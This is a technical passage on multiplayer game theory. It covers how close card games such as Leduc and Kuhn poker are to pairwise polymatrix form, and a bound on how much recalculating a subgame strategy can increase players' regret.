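The guarantee also has a local version, which considers only strategies players might learn by self-play. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a card game called Bad Card. A player with a bad card who stays in loses 1 if either opponent stays in and wins 1 if both fold. The cross-difference is $-1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2$, so the game is not polymatrix. But folding a good card is always a mistake, and no-regret learners stop doing it. If we remove that option, the distance falls to zero.

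### Evidence from small card games

MacQueen and Wright tested the local version on three-player Leduc poker, a simplified game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained 900 sets of strategies with CFR+, a no-regret method for games with hidden information, and divided them into 30 groups. For each group, a second program searched for a constant-sum polymatrix game with small δ and γ.

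On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, so the formula bounds a player's loss at about 0.026. MacQueen and Wright also combined strategies from different training runs within each group and measured the largest loss. The bounds were 1.9 to 3.1 times as large as the measured losses.

In 2010, other researchers reported that self-play with CFR, the original version of the method, was still 0.130 away from equilibrium in this game after 100 million rounds. MacQueen and Wright found that CFR always came within 0.017 after 10,000 rounds, and CFR+ within 0.013 after 1,000. Their finding is what we would expect if the learned strategies lie in a part of the game that is nearly zero-sum and polymatrix.

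The comparison game is a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One player sees a hidden hand and sends one of two signals, and everyone earns 1 if the other two both respond correctly. Separate training runs can give the same signal opposite meanings, so a player who joins a new group may lose the whole payoff of 1. The program's best fit was a game that always pays 0.5, which gives $\delta = 0.5$ and γ close to zero. The bound is therefore 1, which again matches the actual loss.

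The Leduc results provide little evidence about opponents who play in unusual ways, because all the opponents came from the same training method and their strategies were fairly similar. The largest difference within a group averaged about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works well in multiplayer Texas hold 'em because good players stay in a part of the game that is nearly polymatrix, but that game is too large for them to check.

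### Poker as a whole is far from pairwise

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, measured the distance over all profiles, including those that no sensible player would use. In three-player Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, they found four profiles at which one player earns 2, −1.08, −0.67 and 0.25. The cross-difference of these payoffs is 4, so the distance is at least 1, although no payoff in the game exceeds 4. The distance is even larger for Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. In its "blind" version, players do not see one another's bids.

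| Three-player game | Distance δ | δ as a share of the largest payoff | $2n\delta$ as a share of the largest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise showdown | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Kuhn poker | at least 1 | at least 25% | at least 150% |
| Blind Goofspiel, 3 prizes | 2.5 | 50% | 300% |
| Blind Goofspiel, 4 prizes | 4.625 | 51% | 308% |

The last column shows the term that δ would contribute to Li and Huang's own guarantee, described below. For poker and Goofspiel, this term exceeds the largest payoff in the game, so a guarantee based on it would be useless. The results for Leduc poker are consistent with this because they concern only strategies close to those learned by self-play. Bad Card is an example of a game that is far from pairwise overall but exactly pairwise once the players avoid obvious mistakes.

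In the pairwise showdown, three players receive cards and decide whether to bet, and every pair then compares cards for a separate side pot. All the cards come from one deck, so one player's card affects what the others are likely to hold. The game is still exactly polymatrix because, averaged over the deals, the expected payoffs from each side pot depend only on the strategies of the two players involved. A shared pot breaks the pairwise form if its division depends on who has bet.

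### A measure based on total payoffs

Li and Huang study programs that compute a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game, before play begins. During play, the programs recalculate the strategy for the current subgame, which is the part of the game that follows the current situation. In two-player zero-sum games, established methods can ensure that recalculating never makes a strategy easier to exploit. With three or more players, this guarantee fails because value can move between the other players.

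For example, suppose players $i$, $j$ and $k$ in a small polymatrix game all earn 0 under the blueprint. Player $i$ then switches to an action that wins 1 from $j$ and loses 1 to $k$. Player $i$ still earns 0, but $j$ now loses 1 and could avoid the loss by dodging, so $j$'s regret rises from 0 to 1. Checking whether $j$ can now earn more than before would miss this, because dodging only brings $j$ back to 0. The problem shows up instead in $k$'s payoff, which rises from 0 to 1.

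Li and Huang therefore check all the players. If one player recalculates their strategy in a subgame, the largest regret of any player in the whole game rises by at most

$$G + e + \sum_q M_q + \Theta.$$

- $G$ is the most that the recalculating player could gain in the subgame if the others kept to the blueprint.
- $e$ is the part of $G$ that the new strategy fails to collect.
- $M_q$ measures how much more another player $q$ could earn in the subgame than the blueprint would have given them.
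- $\Theta$, the "structural tax", limits how much the sum of all players' payoffs can change.

Let $\rho$ be the probability of reaching the subgame under the blueprint. The tax $\Theta$ is either the difference between the highest and lowest total payoff over all profiles in the game or $\rho$ times the same difference over the possible outcomes of the subgame, whichever is smaller. For example, if the house takes between 0 and 1 chip from the players and the subgame is reached with probability 0.1, the tax is at most 0.1.

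The tax can replace the distance because the proof does not use pairwise payoffs. Player $q$'s regret can grow if the best-response payoff rises or the actual payoff falls. The best-response payoff can rise by at most $M_q$. If the total payoff is constant, $q$'s actual payoff can fall only by as much as the other players gain, and the bound already includes their gains. If the total is not constant, $\Theta$ accounts for the change.

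The tax is never more than $2n\delta$, and it can be much less. It is zero in every constant-sum game, including poker without a house fee, even if the game is far from polymatrix. The tax helps to bound how much a recalculation can increase the players' regrets, whereas MacQueen and Wright's distance bounds how much a player could lose if the others changed their behaviour. In the game with attacks on player 0, for example, the tax is zero, but player 0 can still lose 2 when the others change their behaviour.

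### Testing the guarantee on poker

Li and Huang tested this guarantee on small poker games. They counted a recalculation as harmful if it raised the largest regret by more than 0.02 antes, where an ante is the stake each player puts in at the start. With a standard method from two-player poker, 29% of recalculations were harmful in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc poker. When the player switched to a best response instead, 80% were harmful in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc poker.

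A program can calculate a version of the bound after each recalculation and keep the blueprint if that value exceeds 0.02. This rule rejected every harmful change. With the standard method, it accepted 86% of all changes in Leduc poker but only 41% in Kuhn poker, where many of the rejected changes were harmless.

In six-player Kuhn poker, a typical recalculation took 170 minutes and the check took about 27 seconds. When Li and Huang added a house fee of up to 10% of the pot, the tax was at most 8.4% of the largest payoff in Kuhn poker and 0.7% in Leduc poker.

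The check requires exact best responses to the end of the subgame, so it does not yet cover programs that look only a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, as programs for larger games often do.
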